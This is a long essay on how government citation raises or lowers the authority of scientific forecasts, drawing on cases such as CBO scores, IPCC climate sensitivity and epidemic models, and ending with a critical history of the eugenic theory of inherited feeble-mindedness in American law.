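# How scientific forecasts gain or lose authority when governments cite them

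## What it means for a forecast to have authority

Governments use scientific forecasts to choose policies and to defend them. Treasuries forecast growth, health ministries forecast the course of epidemics, and legislatures ask what a bill will cost before they vote on it. Few of the people who act on these forecasts could check them. Members of parliament who vote on a pension reform, and journalists who report the vote, take the population forecast behind it on someone else's word. When a government adopts a forecast, it gives some people another reason to accept it and others another reason to suspect it.

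The authority of a forecast is the degree to which people accept it, or act on it, without checking it themselves. It can differ between groups, and it can rise or fall even when the forecast stays the same.

### Authority and accuracy

A forecast can have authority without being accurate. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the non-partisan agency that estimates how bills before the US Congress would affect the federal budget, may be the plainest example. Its director sends each estimate, known as a score, to the leaders of Congress as a single figure with no range. The economist Charles Manski, in a column for VoxEU, pointed out that bills often make complicated changes whose effects must be hard to foresee. Congress and the press still followed the scores of the 2010 healthcare bills closely. Manski calls a prediction that people generally accept as true, but that need not be true,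 a "conventional certitude".

Later events do little to correct a Congressional Budget Office (CBO) score, because it measures the difference between the budget with the bill and the budget without it, and only one of those budgets ever comes about. The scores owe their standing largely to the CBO's reputation for impartiality, and Manski (2014) worried that the "social contract" to accept them would eventually break down. He proposed that the CBO publish a low and a high score for each bill, with a fixed convention for choosing a number between them when the accounting needs one. He also considered keeping the current practice, which has some merit because two parties that accept the same rough number can at least argue about the bill instead of the number.

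The space shuttle Challenger is the opposite case, in which nobody in charge accepted a correct prediction. *Science's Uncertain Authority in Policy* (2010), by John Marburger, a physicist and White House science adviser under George W. Bush, retells the story. In January 1986 the engineers who had designed the launch rocket opposed a launch at a predicted 26 to 29 °F (about −3 to −2 °C), because they feared that its O-rings, the seals in its joints, would not close in the cold. NASA officials found serious weaknesses in the engineers' charts. The rocket-maker's managers then decided the evidence was inconclusive and approved the launch, which killed seven people. The officials may well have been right about the charts. They were judging how well the engineers had made their case, since nobody could yet tell whether the prediction was true.

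### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

A forecast's accuracy usually becomes clear late, if at all, so people have to judge it by other signs when it arrives. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), Cash, Clark and colleagues studied why some scientific information influences decisions and some does not, using cases from American water management, international agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries. They concluded in both this paper and *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) that information needs salience, credibility and legitimacy, and that different audiences judge each of these differently.

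Salience is relevance to a choice that somebody faces. A farmer needs to know when the rains will come as well as how much will fall, so even an excellent forecast of the amount alone may go unused. Cash and colleagues cite the Global Biodiversity Assessment, whose scientists worked on questions that held little interest for the parties to the biodiversity treaty, and which those parties largely ignored.

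People consider a claim credible when they judge it technically sound, and legitimate when they judge that it was produced and used fairly, with proper regard for those it affects. The early history of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, shows that strengthening credibility does not necessarily secure legitimacy. Its founders focused on peer review and careful vetting of participants, which served credibility. Participants from developing countries then began to question its legitimacy, asking why so few scientists from poorer countries were taking part.

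Cash and colleagues argue that a claim must be credible enough, relevant enough and produced by a fair enough process, and that great credibility does not make up for an unfair process. They also found that strengthening one of these qualities can weaken another. When officials help frame the scientists' questions, they get more relevant answers, but outsiders may then suspect that politics influenced the science.

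They observe that people who cannot assess a claim judge its credibility "by proxy", looking at who took part, which organisation stood behind it and whether that organisation has been right before. They also observe that people are readier to find a claim credible when others already do. Both observations apply when a government cites a forecast, and a ministry's citation can work as a proxy of this kind.

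The framework is a theory of influence only, and accuracy is not one of its three qualities. Cash and colleagues say that the qualities have thresholds, which vary by issue and over time, but not where those thresholds lie. An analyst who already knows that officials ignored a forecast can therefore always find some quality that fell short. The three terms are more useful for asking questions about a case than for predicting its outcome.

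### Forecasts, projections, scenarios and counterfactual estimates

People use the word "forecast" for several different things. Suppose a woman leaves at ten in the morning to drive 300 kilometres to a wedding. If she tells her hosts that she has a four in five chance of arriving by two, she has made a forecast, which states what will probably happen, ideally with a probability and a date. If she calculates that she would arrive at one by driving at a steady 100 kilometres an hour, she has made a projection, which shows what follows if its assumptions hold. She need not believe that she will drive for three hours without stopping. If she thinks through what she would do if an accident closed the motorway, she is using a scenario, a course of events she chose because it is worth preparing for. If she arrives at half past two and estimates that the train would have got her there an hour earlier,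 she has made a counterfactual estimate of what would have happened under a different decision.

Each of these statements needs different evidence to check it. Arriving at half past two does not refute her forecast of a four-in-five chance of arriving by two, and only a run of such journeys would show whether her odds were accurate. The projection is wrong if she miscalculated, or if she kept to 100 kilometres an hour and still took longer. The scenario was not a prediction, so no arrival time counts against it. Nobody can observe the train journey that she did not take. A host who hears "three hours" and serves lunch at one has mistaken the projection for a forecast, and will think she was wrong if she arrives later.

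A climate forecast is an attempt to estimate how the climate will actually evolve, and is usually probabilistic, according to the IPCC definition reproduced in the California Public Utilities Commission's *Reference Sheet of Climate Adaptation Terms*. A climate projection is a simulated response to a scenario of future emissions. It rests on assumptions about society and technology that "may or may not be realised", according to *Climate Projection*, a glossary entry by the Committee on Earth Observation Satellites. The IPCC (2014) describes its baseline scenarios as "counterfactual constructions" and explicitly not as predictions. They assume no climate policy beyond what governments have already adopted or planned, and are used for comparison with scenarios that include more policy. The IPCC's later *Annex I Glossary* also defines low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes, which assessors consider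 because the damage could be so large, even where other outcomes are more likely.

Not all specialists keep to these definitions, and ministers' speechwriters are unlikely to be more consistent. In *"Prediction" or "Projection"?*, Bray and von Storch (2009) surveyed climate scientists and found that about 29 per cent associated projections with probable developments and about 20 per cent associated predictions with merely possible ones.

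Some critics think the distinction between projections and forecasts is too convenient. Briggs (2014), in *A Scenario Is A Projection Is A Forecast*, a conference abstract that lists him under the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that a modeller whose forecast fails cannot rescue the model by renaming the forecast a projection. He is right about that, because a projection whose assumptions came true but whose result did not is evidence against the model, and modellers should say so. But his title goes further and equates projections with forecasts. If emissions take a different path from the one a modeller assumed, the resulting temperature does not test the calculation, though it may be a good test of whoever told the public to expect the projected temperature.

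### What governments do with research

The standard classification of how officials use research grew out of the work of Carol Weiss, an American scholar of policy evaluation. In instrumental use, the kind most people imagine, an official acts on a finding to solve a particular problem. In conceptual use, research gradually changes how officials see a problem without settling any one decision. In symbolic use, officials cite research to justify a course they have chosen for other reasons, or point to a study in progress as a reason to wait.

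Weiss thought the instrumental picture was misleading, and wrote in a 1977 article that officials "use research less to arrive at solutions than to orient themselves to problems". Carrie Conaway, who has spent her career working between research and policy, thinks this conceptual use is probably far more common than instrumental use. That is hard to prove, because an official whose outlook has changed over ten years may not remember which report started the change.

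Marburger's essay gives good examples of instrumental and symbolic use. In November 2001, after the anthrax letters, the White House asked him how to make a large quantity of contaminated mail safe. His office commissioned research and gave the Postal Service exact instructions for irradiating the mail with electron beams, including the intensity. The scientists had enough authority that the Postal Service used the method at once, but not enough to keep somebody from turning up the intensity, apparently on the theory that more must be safer. Some of the first batches caught fire.

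The symbolic case concerns aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. From April 2001 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) passed on an analyst's view that the tubes were probably for a nuclear weapons programme. Scientists at the Department of Energy, whom Marburger calls probably the world's leading experts in such matters, disputed this immediately, and State Department analysts later did the same. The administration used the CIA version to make its case for war. Marburger thinks senior officials already felt that an invasion was necessary and weighed the experts as a lawyer would, so a small opening for doubt was enough for them. He admits that he was not in the room, and he infers their reasoning from what came out later, including a Senate committee's report of July 2004.

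The wording of a citation seldom shows whether the forecast persuaded the official or the official cited it to justify a decision made for other reasons, since the sentence may be the same in both cases. The order of events is a better guide, because a forecast cannot have produced a decision that came before it.

### Marburger's case that science has no firm authority

Marburger concluded from these experiences that science "has no firm authority in government and public policy". He knew of no country whose official policy required its laws or actions to follow the methods of science. To explain why science carries weight anyway, he turned to the sociologist Max Weber, who held that people accept authority because they believe in the legality of enacted rules, the sanctity of tradition, or the exceptional powers of a particular person, which Weber called charisma. The law does not oblige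 anyone to believe scientists, and science is not a tradition in Weber's sense, so Marburger attributed its authority to charisma. He noted that scientists find this absurd, because to them the whole merit of science is that it does not depend on remarkable individuals, but a politician who has never watched science being done sees only people with a striking record of being right.

A statute, however, can give a report legal force before anyone can judge its credibility, and the report can keep that force even if it proves not to be credible. In 1992 Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to base its safety rules for a planned nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain, in Nevada, on a report that the National Research Council had not yet written. The report, published in 1995, implied that science did not rule out safety guidelines covering up to a million years. Marburger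 thought that no credible method could be tested over such a span, and the EPA itself changed its approach for the period after the first 10,000 years. A federal appeals court nonetheless held that the agency had departed from the report and made it start again. A member of the committee behind the report said that he had never expected anyone to use it this way.

In *Physics World*, the philosopher Robert Crease accepts much of this but thinks Weber's list is too short. He adds trust, which people place in those they have seen in enough settings to know how they behave, such as postal workers. He suggests that science could gain authority without needing star scientists if more people could see the testing and open argument behind a result.

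Some evidence supports Crease's view. In *Under what conditions is science considered relevant and authoritative in policymaking?*, a study for the British Academy, Oliver and Pearce (2023) combined a review of published research with interviews and public workshops. They concluded that using science does not in itself make a policy more trusted, and that people trust institutions, leaders and processes they see as competent, honest and fair. Marburger's stronger point still holds, because people give the kind of trust Crease describes voluntarily and can withdraw it.

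### Whose belief, and how to see it change

People grant or withdraw a forecast's authority for different reasons, depending on their position. Other scientists look at its method and data. Officials want a forecast they can use in time for a decision. A court may consider only whether an agency followed the law, as the Yucca Mountain judges did. Members of the public often can't follow the technical argument and may rely on the speaker's title instead. A campaigner told Oliver and Pearce that pointing out every error a scientist made in a broadcast debate would not help, because listeners would be unable to follow and the scientist had the title.

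The public also consists of many audiences. Oliver and Pearce call these "publics", which form around particular issues. When monkeypox spread in 2022, European advisers described a new threat to contain, while African clinicians saw a disease they had long lived with getting attention and money because it had reached richer countries. The public also divides along political lines. Oliver and Pearce cite American evidence that support for science is weaker on the political right, and other work which finds that such divisions concern particular issues, not science as a whole. In a deeply divided argument, each camp may have its own confident experts. Manski uses the phrase "duelling certitudes" for contradictory predictions that rest on different assumptions. *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026) applies his terms to the United States, where the American Meteorological Society has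 declared that those who study the evidence overwhelmingly agree, and a 2025 Department of Energy report firmly rejects policies that rely on mainstream climate research. An official who endorses either side will probably raise that side's standing with one camp and lower it with the other.

Evidence that a forecast gained or lost authority is indirect. Citations in official documents are the easiest to count, and they show that officials found a forecast usable. But they do not show whether a citation shaped a decision or an official added it afterwards, and they miss conceptual use almost entirely. Surveys measure belief more directly, but they usually cover trust in science or scientists in general rather than in one forecast, and their averages can hide growing division. British survey evidence cited by Oliver and Pearce shows that overall trust in science had risen since the COVID-19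 pandemic, but that the split between trust and distrust had also widened.

A retraction, in which a journal withdraws a paper, is a much clearer sign that a forecast has lost authority, at least among scientists. But journals retract papers for serious error or misconduct, so an honest forecast that turns out wrong normally stays in the literature, and a government report may never have been in a journal. Rulings by courts and regulators are valuable evidence of what an institution did with a forecast, because they have dates, reasons and consequences, but they don't reliably show what anyone believed.

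Published replies by other experts are the best evidence of a forecast's credibility, because a good reply identifies the assumption its author thinks is wrong. However, only experts who care enough write replies, and the rest may stay silent because they agree or because they are busy. People who heard the forecast from a minister may also never see a reply in a specialist journal.

Timing makes all of this evidence hard to interpret. If a forecast gains citations after a president quotes it, it may have been gaining them already, or the event that led the president to quote it, such as an epidemic, may have led others to cite it too. Crediting the president requires knowing what would have happened without the quotation, which can only be estimated. Records from before and after the quotation, and from more than one audience, make a judgement possible, though rarely certain.

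## How a government's citation can raise or lower a forecast's authority

Scholars have proposed several ways a government's citation could make people more or less willing to believe a forecast. There are a few survey experiments on trust, but most of the evidence comes from case studies of dams, missiles and climate policy. The case studies provide good evidence of how officials and scientists behaved, but weaker evidence of what other people came to believe.

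### Numbers as a defence for exposed officials

The historian Theodore Porter argued in his 1995 book *Trust in Numbers* that officials turn to calculation when other people distrust them. An official whose position is secure can justify building a dam by her own judgement, but one with powerful rivals needs a reason that does not seem to depend on her, such as a number calculated by fixed rules. In *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996), Porter calls quantification a "technology of distance" because numbers can persuade people far outside the small group that produced them.

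His main example is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways. The congressmen who oversaw the Corps wanted projects for their own districts and seldom checked its calculations closely. A 1936 law then required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before Congress could authorise the project, and spending on such projects rose sharply. Electricity companies objected to public dams, and railways objected to canals. Both sent people to the hearings to ask how the Corps had estimated future freight and what interest rate it had assumed. They won few of these disputes, but they made the engineers explain their methods.

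A dispute between the Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, which built irrigation dams in the West, pushed the process further. Both agencies wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. A presidential directive gave the job to the Corps if flood control would bring the greater benefit, and to the Bureau if irrigation would. The agencies measured benefits differently and reached contradictory answers. The dispute lasted more than a decade and convinced the government that it needed uniform methods and academic economists to apply them.

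A minister who cites a model's figure can likewise present a choice as a calculation. If the figure holds up under hostile questioning, people who think little of the minister may still accept it. But Porter explains why officials want numbers better than he explains why audiences believe them. In *Trust in Numbers*, an essay he wrote 25 years after the book of the same name, he describes trust in numbers as "a more or less conscious decision to put aside complications". People can make that decision without much faith in the number, and the Corps's opponents plainly had no faith in the Corps's numbers.

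Numbers may not need to look impersonal to have authority, either. Jerome Ravetz's *In Numbers We Trust*, a 1997 review of Porter's book, recalls that Victorian accountants and actuaries fended off standard methods by asking the government to rely on their professional skill. He adds that everyone in environmental risk assessment knows that values and assumptions influence the calculations, and he thinks admitting this makes the field stronger. Porter's mechanism should therefore work best where well-funded opponents openly challenge officials, as they often do in the United States, and less well where people still defer to professionals.

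### Advisory bodies and the line between science and policy

Officials can also gain authority from an expert committee. In *The Fifth Branch* (1990), Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, studied the panels that advise American regulators. When a decision is disputed, the agency refers it to a panel, which treats some of the questions as science and leaves the rest to the agency as policy. Sociologists call this sorting "boundary work". Once the panel has labelled a question scientific, people without the right qualifications find it hard to contest the answer, and the agency can cite the answer as one it did not choose. Jasanoff found that panels and agencies negotiate which questions count as scientific, and that the arrangement worked best politically when they left room for that negotiation.

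The IPCC draws authority from a similar source. Hulme observes in *Scientific Consensus-seeking* that people widely believe the panel's authority depends on scientists "speaking with one voice".

This standing can weaken if outsiders come to see the line as a political choice. In *Boundary Objects*, Bård Lahn describes what happened to a table in the IPCC's 2007 report that gave the emission cuts rich countries as a group would have to make to keep warming below 2 °C. Negotiators at that year's climate conference in Bali widely used it as a common basis for discussing who should do what, and it became known as the Bali Box. The scientists behind it later published the reductions that developing countries would also have to make. Critics then attacked the numbers as unfair, disputing value judgments that had been part of them from the start, and the box lost its authority.

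Agreement among scientists may also achieve less than officials hope. In *Cosmopolitan Knowledge*, Jasanoff notes that people had long expected scientific agreement to make political action easier, yet the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit achieved little. Van der Sluijs and colleagues (2010) argue that the search for consensus hid scientific and political dissent, and so politicised climate science. But Copenhagen is weak evidence against the authority of the forecasts, because governments can believe the same forecast and still disagree about who should pay.

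### Distance from the research

Drawing partly on his earlier study of nuclear missile guidance, MacKenzie (1998) argues in *The Certainty Trough* that people have the fewest doubts about a piece of knowledge when they rely on it and are committed to the programme behind it, but did not do the work themselves. The people who produced the knowledge see its weak points and have moderate doubts, and opponents of the programme have the most. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the research, the line dips in the middle, which gives the trough its name. The missile programme's doubters included supporters of bomber aircraft such as Barry Goldwater, who made missile accuracy an issue in his 1964 presidential campaign.

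A minister who cites a forecast is usually more certain of it than the modellers are, because he depends on the result and did not see the runs that failed or the parameters that somebody had to guess. When he repeats the forecast in public, listeners hear it with his level of confidence. The climate scientist Katharine Hayhoe gave a modeller's view in The Christian Science Monitor's *Behind the climate hype*: "The more you know about models, the less you trust them". She still relies on climate models, which scientists constantly check against observations.

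Myanna Lahsen tested the idea by observing and interviewing climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists who work with them. She found it hard to separate producers from users, because many groups contribute to a large climate model. She also found that modellers were sometimes worse than users at spotting their own models' shortcomings. These findings undermine the neat curve, but they weaken the point about ministers less, because ministers are certainly not producers. A minister who asks modellers how much to trust their model may therefore not get the most critical answer.

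### Ranges that become hard to move

Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. In 1979 the American meteorologist Jule Charney estimated it from two climate models, one of which gave 2 °C and the other 4 °C. According to Gavin Schmidt's *Climate sensitivity* (2006), Charney added half a degree at each end for error, giving a range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C. The IPCC was still using that range in 2001.

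In a 1998 article, Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues called climate sensitivity an "anchoring device". As Lahn retells their account, modellers first used the concept to compare models. It then became shorthand in assessment reports for how much warming to expect, and in 1995 Bert Bolin, who chaired the IPCC, made the estimated range one of his main messages to governments at the first conference of the UN climate treaty in Berlin. Because governments now wanted to know the figure, scientists had a new reason to treat it as a property of the real climate and to try to narrow the range. The range gave both groups a fixed point of reference, and anyone who wanted to change it would have had to explain the change to negotiators as well as to other scientists.

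The range may also have stayed the same because the evidence kept supporting it. Carbon Brief's *How scientists estimate climate sensitivity* attributes its width to uncertain feedbacks, such as the response of clouds and water vapour to warming. Although the numbers stayed the same, their meaning changed. The early range was informal and matched no particular probability, but by 2014 the IPCC was calling 1.5 to 4.5 °C "likely", its term for a probability of at least 66 per cent. In 2020, Steven Sherwood and an international team narrowed the range by raising the bottom to 2.3 °C and leaving the top at 4.5 °C. Anchoring helps explain why people kept quoting the same two numbers, but it is not evidence that the numbers were wrong.

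Lock-in is worse: a scientific claim survives in law or official practice after the science has changed. Porter found something close to this in water planning, where cost-benefit analysis, "once put in place, could not be turned back". Opponents could hold the engineers to the standard in hearings and lawsuits, so the engineers could no longer go back to relying on their own judgement. Research money can have a similar effect. *Mixing Science and Politics* (2024), a chapter in a book on climate risk, warns that government funding can draw scientists towards a narrow range of projects that support policies the government already prefers. Researchers may then cite an official forecast because grants favour work that uses it.

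### A reason to search for flaws

When a government uses a forecast to justify a costly policy, everyone who would bear the cost gains a reason to attack it, which few people outside the field had while it was only in a journal. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Government, Politics, Science, and Trust* (2015), David Goldston of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, said that politicians play science as the "ultimate trump card", so their opponents can win only if they "knock the scientist off the pedestal". He also warned that Americans generally dislike politicians and may extend that dislike to science they see politicians using. That could lower a forecast's authority even if nobody found anything wrong with it.

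A sound forecast sometimes survives hostile scrutiny, but scrutiny often fails to settle an argument. Daniel Sarewitz, an American scholar of science policy, explained why in *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (2004). Several disciplines study different parts of a complex problem with different methods, so people on opposite sides can each find respectable research that fits their values, and further research may give both sides more. Sarewitz concluded that people should first argue out their values through politics, after which science could help them pursue the goals they had chosen.

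In the climate debate, for example, Petersen (2008), in *The practice of climate simulation and its social and political context*, reports that coal and oil lobbyists tended to cite only the lower part of the IPCC's projections, while some environmental lobbyists treated the upper part as the most likely. Some environmentalists complained that the models could not represent abrupt climate changes, and concluded that governments should be more cautious. The industry lobby could use the same complaint to dismiss the models altogether.

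Sarewitz's argument is less persuasive if it implies that evidence never closes a question. Petersen notes that by 2008 many critics of climate policy accepted that the earth's surface had warmed by about half a degree in 50 years. Their dispute had narrowed to whether scientists could use models to show that people had caused the warming.

### Political arguments conducted as arguments about science

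The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. thinks that scientists cause some of the damage themselves. In *The Honest Broker* (2007) he argues that policy disputes usually come from different values, which data cannot reconcile. People on each side still claim that science supports them, because that sounds better than saying what they want. Pielke calls scientists who join in while claiming only to report the facts "stealth issue advocates". If the public then decides that scientists' conclusions follow from their politics, science becomes politicised, meaning that people believe the scientists on their own side and ignore the rest.

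*Devaluing Science*, Jonathan Adler's 2007 *New Atlantis* review of Pielke's book, recounts Pielke's example of *The Skeptical Environmentalist* (2001), in which the Danish statistician Bjørn Lomborg disputed many gloomy claims about the environment. *Scientific American* published a set of attacks on it under a heading that described them as science defending itself. Pielke thought the critics were defending a political position, and that admitting this in the heading would have given them far less authority. He wants more scientists to act as "honest brokers", who set out the available policies and their likely consequences and leave the choice to others.

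Adler agrees with much of this but thinks that Pielke blames scientists for something legislators often cause. Under the US Clean Air Act, once the EPA finds that a pollutant endangers health, it must regulate, even if the prescribed measures are a poor fit. In the 1970s, the agency had to devote effort to lead from smelters and other industrial sources, although everyone understood that most of the danger came from vehicles. When the law makes a policy follow automatically from a scientific finding, anyone who dislikes the policy has to fight the finding, and it would make little difference if scientists were more modest.

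Organised campaigns are another rival explanation. According to Demeritt (2006), conservative think tanks and industry-funded groups spent millions of dollars spreading the claim that global warming was a hoax. Such a campaign could lower a forecast's authority even if scientists behaved carefully. Pielke's account would be more convincing if trust fell much more where scientists had taken sides than where they had kept quiet.

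### Lost caveats

A scientific paper usually states its assumptions and the uncertainty in its result. Its summary has room for fewer of these caveats, a minister's speech may have room for none, and a law often has to specify a single number. The caveats can disappear without anyone lying, because each writer can leave out what the next reader seems not to need.

The IPCC's measure for comparing greenhouse gases lost its caveats as governments adopted it. In the late 1980s some governments, particularly that of the United States, wanted a climate agreement to cover other gases as well as carbon dioxide. This required a common unit, so scientists developed "global warming potentials", which convert each gas into an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. The conversion depends heavily on the period chosen. Methane leaves the atmosphere much sooner than carbon dioxide, so a tonne of it counts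 for more over 20 years than over 100. The IPCC's first report therefore gave values for three periods, "as candidates for discussion". As Lahn recounts, policymakers soon treated the measure as a plain fact about the climate, and used it to set national commitments and price carbon credits. Changing it would now alter countries' obligations and the value of those credits, which is a strong reason to keep it as it is.

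Authors can also lose caveats themselves by giving more digits than they can justify. *Covid-19's known unknowns* criticises an influential 2020 epidemic model for predicting "approximately 510 000 deaths" when a reasonable allowance for uncertainty would have rounded this to half a million.

When a minister cites a forecast without its caveats, the forecast probably gains authority at first, because a bare number is easier to repeat and act on. It can lose authority later if a critic compares the paper with the speech and the difference looks like deception. The scientists may then take the blame for the minister's wording. This later damage is far from automatic, because it seems to require someone with a reason to check the paper. Global warming potentials, for example, kept their official role even though the scientists who developed them had doubts from the beginning.

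A government citing a forecast also has to leave out some detail, because a minister who recited every assumption would help nobody. Lahn argues that scientists and negotiators could work together only because they had simplified measures. The serious omissions are caveats that would have changed the decision, such as "if nobody does anything".

### Forecasts that change what happens

In a 1936 article, the sociologist Robert Merton argued that predictions about people can change what happens, unlike predictions of the return of Halley's comet. Marx had predicted that workers would grow poorer as wealth became more concentrated. His prediction helped to inspire trade unions and socialist movements, which in Merton's view slowed that trend. Such a forecast is self-defeating because it prompts action that prevents the predicted outcome. In 1948 Merton described the opposite case, the self-fulfilling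 prophecy, in which a sound bank fails because depositors hear a rumour that it is about to fail and rush to withdraw their money.

A government's citation can strengthen a forecast's self-fulfilling or self-defeating effect, because more people hear the forecast and some of them have the power to act on it. A self-fulfilling forecast then appears more accurate than it was, and a self-defeating one appears less accurate. The economist Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that a forecaster who knows how people will react to a prediction can, under certain conditions, publish one that is still correct after they have reacted, but few forecasters know that much about people's reactions.

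Suppose a model projects that an epidemic will kill 500,000 people if nobody acts. The government quotes the figure and closes schools and workplaces, which prevents 90 per cent of the deaths, and 50,000 people die. Critics mistakenly conclude that the model was wrong by a factor of ten, because they compare deaths in a country that acted with a projection for one that did not. The projection can be judged only as an estimate of deaths without action.

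The example simply states that the action prevented 90 per cent of the deaths. In a real epidemic nobody would know the percentage, and everything depends on it:

deaths observed = deaths without action × (1 − share prevented)

There were 50,000 deaths. If the action prevented 90 per cent of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred, there would have been 500,000 without it, and the projection was right. If it prevented 50 per cent, there would have been 100,000, and the projection was five times too high. If it prevented 95 per cent, there would have been a million, and the projection was half the true figure. The critics' claim that the projection was ten times too high is correct only if the action saved nobody.

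Using the model to estimate the share due to the government's measures would be circular. A country that did nothing would be a better comparison if one existed, but its people might be younger or live further apart, and the disease might have arrived there later. They may also have read the forecast and stayed at home without being ordered to. If "without action" means that nobody changes their behaviour at all, the projection describes something that would probably not have happened even if the government had done nothing, because frightened people take precautions. The calculation could then be correct and still be a poor guide to what the government's measures achieved.

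Parts of the model are easier to check, because researchers can measure how fast the disease spread before anyone reacted and what share of infected people died. If the modellers also published a projection for the measures the government actually took, researchers can compare it directly with the 50,000. A match would be encouraging but not conclusive, because a model that overestimated both the disease and the effect of the measures could reach the right total by luck. Nguyen (2024), in *Confidence in Covid-19 models*, warns more generally against presenting a model's raw outputs as direct projections when policy depends on them, since the model may be wrong.

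The government's defenders have to meet the same standard. They can credit almost any low death toll to the policy. Until somebody independently estimates how much of the gap between the forecast and the actual toll was due to the policy, the claim that the forecast worked is no better tested than the claim that it was ten times too high.

### What each mechanism predicts

If these mechanisms operate in real cases, they should leave different traces.

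| Mechanism | What one should find | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers protect exposed officials | Officials lean on the figure more as opposition grows, and talk about the method instead of their own judgement | Officials who face no serious challenge rely on it just as much |
| An advisory body lends its standing | Judges, journalists and officials defend the forecast by naming the body | They treat the forecast the same way before and after the body endorses it |
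| Distance hides uncertainty | Officials state the forecast more confidently than the people who made it | The makers were equally confident in their own paper |
| Anchoring and lock-in | The number stays the same while methods change; in lock-in, it stays in law after researchers have dropped it | Officials revise the number soon after researchers do |
| Opponents search for flaws | Criticism grows after the citation and comes mostly from people whom the policy would cost | Criticism was already growing, or comes mostly from experts with no stake |
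| Politicisation | Belief divides by party after the citation, even on technical points | Belief rises or falls by similar amounts in every party |
| Loss of caveats | Assumptions in the paper are missing from the speech or law, and critics later quote the paper against the official | The paper never stated those assumptions |
| A self-defeating forecast | Action follows the forecast, and critics compare the result with the figure for no action | The action came first, or too late to affect the result |

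A government's citation can affect a forecast's authority in several ways at once. An advisory body's endorsement may persuade judges while giving the policy's opponents a reason to check the forecast's sources. Hostile replies are particularly easy to misread as an effect of the citation, because a bad forecast attracts them whether or not a government cites it. Readers need to check whether the replies found a real error, and whether specialists had already pointed it out before any official quoted the forecast.

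## The theory of inherited feeble-mindedness in American law

In the early twentieth century, American doctors and officials used "feeble-minded" for people with a wide range of intellectual disabilities, and often for people who were simply poor and badly behaved. The psychologist Henry Goddard claimed that a single inherited factor caused the condition. His claim became part of the scientific case for eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by controlling who has children, and for state laws allowing forced sterilisation. Specialists had found serious faults in the theory years before the Supreme Court upheld one of those laws in 1927.

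### Goddard's family studies

Goddard thought that feeble-mindedness was a recessive trait, of the kind Gregor Mendel had found in peas. A recessive trait appears only in someone who inherits the gene for it from both parents. A person with one copy is a carrier, who does not have the trait but can pass the gene on. On average, a quarter of the children of two carriers will have the trait. If both parents have the trait, all their children will too.

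Goddard ran the research laboratory at a training school for feeble-minded children in Vineland, New Jersey. He set out the theory in *The Kallikak Family* (1912), a very popular book about one family, and two years later in a longer study with the family histories of 327 of the school's children. Reviewers were impressed. In *Feeble-mindedness* (1915), the editor of the *Journal of Heredity* thought the histories complete enough for anyone to draw conclusions from them. In *Feeble-Mindedness; Its Cause and Consequences*, a review in a medical journal, Duggan (1915) repeated as fact that half of all paupers, habitual drunkards and prostitutes were feeble-minded.

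The editor also quoted a definition of a feeble-minded person as someone whose arrested development left him unable to perform his duties "in the position of life to which he is born". This should have worried him, because a labourer's son and a lawyer's son with the same abilities could receive different diagnoses, and no gene could account for the difference.

*Eugenics and Modern Biology* (Allen, 2011) collects the objections that scientists raised at the time. In 1913 David Heron of the Galton Laboratory in London, himself a committed eugenicist, attacked the work of Goddard and of Charles Davenport, who directed the Eugenics Record Office at Cold Spring Harbor, New York. When two apparently normal parents had a feeble-minded child, the American researchers assumed that both parents were carriers. They then searched the family's history for relatives they could describe as feeble-minded.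 They also claimed that their ratios matched Mendel's when their own data showed otherwise.

Much of the data was gossip. One fieldworker from the Eugenics Record Office relied on the memories of a few old settlers to describe William Dack, a Pennsylvania man who had died almost fifty years earlier. They recalled a silly fellow who drank and stole sheep. Even accurate histories could not have separated heredity from upbringing, because families share homes and meals as well as genes. Davenport, for example, published family histories that supposedly showed that pellagra, a disease caused by poor diet, was inherited.

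Researchers who accepted the theory also began to find feeble-mindedness where others had not looked for it. *At a Glance*, a study of eugenic family charts, describes how Arthur Estabrook reinterpreted the Jukes, a family whose crimes Richard Dugdale had investigated. Dugdale had paid little attention to mental disability and associated their crimes with excessive physical vigour. Estabrook, following a remark of Goddard's, attributed the crimes to inherited feeble-mindedness.

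*Eugenics and the Genetics Society* (Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026) reports that later scholars found embellishment and fabrication in Goddard's research. Readers in 1913 could not have known this, but they could have seen the circular reasoning, because Heron had pointed it out. His attack had little effect, and Spencer and Paul (2000) called their history of it *The failure of a scientific critique*. This may have been partly because Heron's laboratory was already suspicious of Mendelian genetics.

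### Laughlin, Congress and the Supreme Court

Harry Laughlin, the superintendent of the Eugenics Record Office, did more than anyone to carry these ideas into law. In 1914 he published a plan for reducing hereditary defects by sterilisation, and he later drafted a model law for states to copy. Goddard's theory gave people who already favoured sterilisation a simple biological reason for it. The theory cannot have started the sterilisation laws, because Indiana passed one in 1907, five years before the Kallikak book.

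Laughlin also advised the House of Representatives committee on immigration as its "expert eugenics agent". His best-known evidence concerned crime, but it rested on the same belief that heredity explained behaviour. In 1921 he asked prison superintendents to list their inmates by nationality, and he compared each nationality's share of the prisoners with its share of the population. Northern Europeans were at or below the expected level, and southern and eastern Europeans were well above it. He attributed the difference to inherited tendencies when he presented it to the committee in November 1922.

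Joseph Gilman, who taught at the University of Pittsburgh's business school, criticized Laughlin's figures in 1924. Prisons held twelve times as many men as women, and most prisoners were young. Immigrants were also more likely to be men, who often came ahead of their families, but Laughlin had not corrected for age or sex. He had also compared prisoners in 1921 with the census of 1910, so people who arrived in between could be counted among the prisoners but not in the population. Laughlin had defended using the older census when he published the figures, arguing that immigrants needed time to get into trouble. That might justify some adjustment, but not the use of an eleven-year-old census. Prisons in the north-east, where European immigrants were concentrated, had also answered his questionnaire more often than prisons elsewhere.

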